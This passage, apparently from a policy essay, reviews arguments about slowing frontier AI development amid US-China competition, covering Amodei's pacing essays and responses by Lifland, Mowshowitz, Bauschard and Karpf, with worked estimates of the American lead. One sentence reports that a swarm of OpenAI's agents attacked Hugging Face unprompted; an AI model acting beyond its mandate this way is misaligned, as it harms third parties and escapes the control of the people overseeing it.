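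By the same reasoning, the American developer could match its counterpart's speed with under a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security or serving customers. With twice the counterpart's research computing, it would be about 1.4 times as fast and would still extend its lead. This kind of slowdown is much milder than the pause in the original argument, because it limits computing power for research but lets companies keep deploying their models.

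The argument's weak point is that the nine-to-one ratio compares countries, while individual companies train the models. Parrack considers the possibility that China would pool its chips and the United States couldn't. Several Chinese companies working together might then match one American company, even though China has far fewer chips in total. The argument also depends on export controls holding.

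Parrack's point about security is harder to answer. If spies can steal a model's weights, the lead may vanish overnight, however large it is on benchmarks. In that case, continuing at full speed would do little to protect the lead, while a slowdown would give companies time to improve their security. Some slowing may do no harm anyway, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

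### Amodei's essays on pacing

After R1, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had argued for stronger chip controls. In September 2026, he also argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek agreement with China and other authoritarian states.

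He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risks, and that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. But a year or two is longer than any recent estimate of that lead. Both claims can be true only if Chinese developers also slow down, or if American developers slow down gradually and Chinese developers depend on them.

Suppose the critical level is 14 points above today's frontier. American companies would reach it in one year at full speed and two years at half speed, so slowing down would gain them Amodei's extra year. A follower that starts eight points behind, moves at the full American speed and doesn't depend on American progress would get there in about 19 months. That is five months before the slowed American companies, so the world would gain only seven months. If half the follower's speed depended on theirs,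 it would need about 25 months, so the world would gain the whole year and the American companies would stay narrowly ahead.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable," partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. He now argued that the American lead left room for precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Amodei answers worries about China by saying that America has other ways to restrain it and is far enough ahead to take reasonable care. Amodei also backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Mowshowitz agrees with him on all of this.

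Dario Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, with wide uncertainty. If Chinese developers did not slow down, an American lead of three months, about what the Progress Index showed in early December, would be enough to cover the first delay but not the second. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would shorten the delays to about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

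Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks this falls far short. In his view, making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead is nowhere near that long, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that the offer is serious. If talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. That fallback is sensible in principle, but an American government could follow it only if it knew how fast Chinese developers were moving, including on unreleased models.

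Leavy takes the short American lead as a reason not to slow down, while Lifland takes it as a reason to negotiate. Others doubt that the lead deserves so much weight. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger that Amodei sees in a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated." He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination. He is challenging the premise that a Chinese lead would do more harm than the pause would prevent. No measurement of the gap can support that premise by itself.

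ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* had criticized the May policy paper more harshly, comparing Anthropic's views on China to religious dogma that contrary evidence can't shift. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the question. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that the company was winning the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing down, and objects to letting the industry police itself. If every company slowed by the same amount, Anthropic would stay in front. The November essay partly answers the objection to self-policing by calling for legislation, including government power to block even Anthropic's own models.
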